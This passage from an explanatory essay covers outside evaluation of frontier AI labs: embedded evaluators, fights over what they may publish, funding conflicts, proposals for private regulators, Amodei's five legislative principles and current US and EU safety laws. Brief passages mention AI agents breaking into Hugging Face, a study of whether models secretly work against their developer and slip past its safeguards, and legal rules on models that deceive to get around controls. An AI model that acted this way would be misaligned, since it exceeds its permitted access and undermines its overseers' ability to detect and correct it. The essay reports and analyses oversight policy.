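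In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

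Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can examine | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | A narrow question | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More internal information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge |
| Third, such as METR | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as the second level |

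OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which specialises in examining the inside of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

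In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is pleased with the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. The evaluators are limited to agreed topics and selected records, so they cannot follow a worrying clue from one project to another as an employee can. Still, OpenAI gave them this access without being legally required to.

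None of these evaluators can stop a model. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, who work for an agency that can punish the bank.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

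Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic appeared to soften its position within days, shortly before it announced METR's terms.

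Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only when the evaluator was new. OpenAI said it wanted only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

Companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who works at OpenAI this year could take its secrets to Anthropic next year. However, the facts a rival would most like to know are often the ones that show how dangerous a model is, so a developer that decides what counts as secret can hide a bad result without disputing it. A columnist in Financial Express proposes that an independent security expert settle disputes over what is secret, and that the published report list every redaction and the reason for it.

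Evaluators can also limit the damage by telling readers what is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses one of Anthropic's risk reports, discloses that METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR tried to point out where its conclusions relied on evidence that the public couldn't see. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

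The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why outside investigators need expertise. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they noticed gaps in the records and spent six days there over three visits. With less expertise, they might have missed the gaps and written a confident report from incomplete records.

OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually had. But they also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. That admission matters because METR and Redwood had reason to worry about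 access even though they had no financial need for OpenAI to like the report.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. A CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an evaluator learns less from interviews if employees think they could be fired for talking.

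### Who pays AI's evaluators

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group.

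This arrangement failed in Gujarat, where the plant chose and paid the auditor. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't seem to meet. But Accenture is far too large to depend on one customer for its survival, as a small audit firm might.

METR, which has a different source of money, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, equal to about seven years of the American AI institute's budget. Nonprofits with their own funds don't have to please a customer, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions their independence too. It points out that many of them have grown on donations from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and that their staff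 and boards overlap with one another and with the industry. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Gyges adds that METR has disclosed its staff's strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

These ties could bias evaluators toward either alarm or leniency. A donor who fears AI may prefer alarming findings, while an evaluator with friends at Anthropic may want to spare them embarrassment. The field is so small that most people who know enough to evaluate frontier models have worked for or alongside the people who build them. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave evaluators who know too little about the models, as the FAA knew too little about MCAS.

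Anthropic has suggested a remedy much like the one in Gujarat. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes a policy framework the company published in June 2026. Every frontier developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

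Frontier AI companies could pay for independent evaluation through a central public fund. If five of them each contributed $40 million a year, the fund would raise $200 million a year. That equals the annual value of Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture and is 20 times what the American AI institute receives. Anthropic's contribution would be about 0.1% of its revenue. An agency could then assign and pay the evaluators, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Companies couldn't be trusted to set this up voluntarily, because a company that disliked its assigned evaluator could leave.

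### Private regulators with public licences

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. A government would decide what results the companies must achieve. Each company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would set detailed rules, run tests and enforce compliance. The government would check whether each regulator's clients achieved the required results and withdraw the regulator's licence if they didn't.

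Suppose a government decided that no model may meaningfully help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. One private regulator might require filters on the model's answers, and another might require companies to remove the relevant papers from the training data. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest method that worked. Officials would not need to rewrite the rules every time the technology changed, which addresses the worry that governments are too slow.

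The proposal depends on the government's ability to measure results. The government can do that for common failures, such as a medical chatbot giving wrong doses. For the most serious dangers, it can't wait for catastrophes to happen, so it would have to judge the regulators by tests and would need its own expert testers.

Companies would also still choose and pay their regulators. A private regulator with hundreds of clients could lose one by being strict and stay in business. But there are only about five frontier companies, so a regulator might have just one or two as clients, and losing one could put it out of business. The government might then hesitate to withdraw a regulator's licence if only one other was available. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposal for private assessors in the United States, argues that a government-run assessment could be faster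 and more independent with only about five laboratories to examine. Regulatory markets therefore seem better suited to the thousands of businesses that use AI than to the few that train frontier models.

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 took up parts of the idea. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and an early version gave certified companies some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also weakened the courts' power to make a company pay damages if its certifier had been too lenient. AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have required AI auditors to enrol on a public register and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill became law that year.

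### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he went further and set out five principles for federal legislation, which Stanton lists:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
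2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable new model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
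5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies could make more capable models only as fast as their safeguards improved.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that under the fifth principle, the government could block the training or use of a model if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. This resembles the promise Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February, but it would bind every company. Amodei seems to have decided that such a promise can last only if rivals must keep it too.

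The five principles would be a minimum, and states could pass stricter laws. Unlike the early version of SB 813, the plan would not protect companies from lawsuits.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in it "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating", as quoted by Common Dreams. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of self-improving models a year, and a 60-day wait about six, compared with 26 under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. The legal limit would therefore slow a runaway process considerably, but even four generations a year would be very fast, which may be why Yoon thinks the plan falls short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, so the limit's effect would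 depend heavily on how willing that agency was to use its power.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, object that nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a particular model will become dangerous. If they are right, case-by-case testing could give unsafe companies what they call a "stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to relying on the second principle, but it applies less to the waiting period, which doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do.

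Thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that mandatory tests or audits would have "teeth" unless the law specifies what happens after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology found this weakness in a proposal to make the American AI institute evaluate every frontier model before release. The AI institute could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through by running out of time. A safer rule would keep the model off the market until the agency decided, although companies would then have a strong reason to complain about delays.

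Like Sacks, other critics think the plan would favour large firms. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said that rules written for laboratories with many lawyers would let the established companies "close the club behind them", according to a paraphrase by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. He also complained that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but not how to make the officials who control it trustworthy. The second complaint deserves an answer. Amodei could strengthen the administrative process he wants for such decisions by proposing that companies have a right to appeal to a court and that the agency must publish its reasons.

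### What the law already compels

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study that offers guidance on such laws, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while allowing government to check what they say. The approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). The field is small enough that one of the study's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

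Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law would not have stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from weakening their promises to pause. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require companies to publish safety frameworks and test results, and proposes that federal law add regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

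New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act is stronger. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, as well as to run tests and report incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

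| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When regulators can enforce it | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From August 2026 |

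A $1 million fine in California would hardly affect Anthropic's decisions, because the company takes in that much revenue in about 15 minutes. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost it about $1 billion.

California's SB 53 requires companies to report only some safety incidents. A company must report that it has lost control of a model only if someone has died or been injured. It must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so the law may not have required OpenAI to tell the state.

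The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A break-in that the victim soon contains might not qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice is better on this point because companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

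These laws are too new to judge by their penalties. New York can't yet enforce its law, the European Commission has had its powers for only four months, and California has had less than a year. Tom's Guide reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories, but its authority to do so doesn't come from any of these laws. The export controls that the American government used against Anthropic in June 2026 didn't come from them either.
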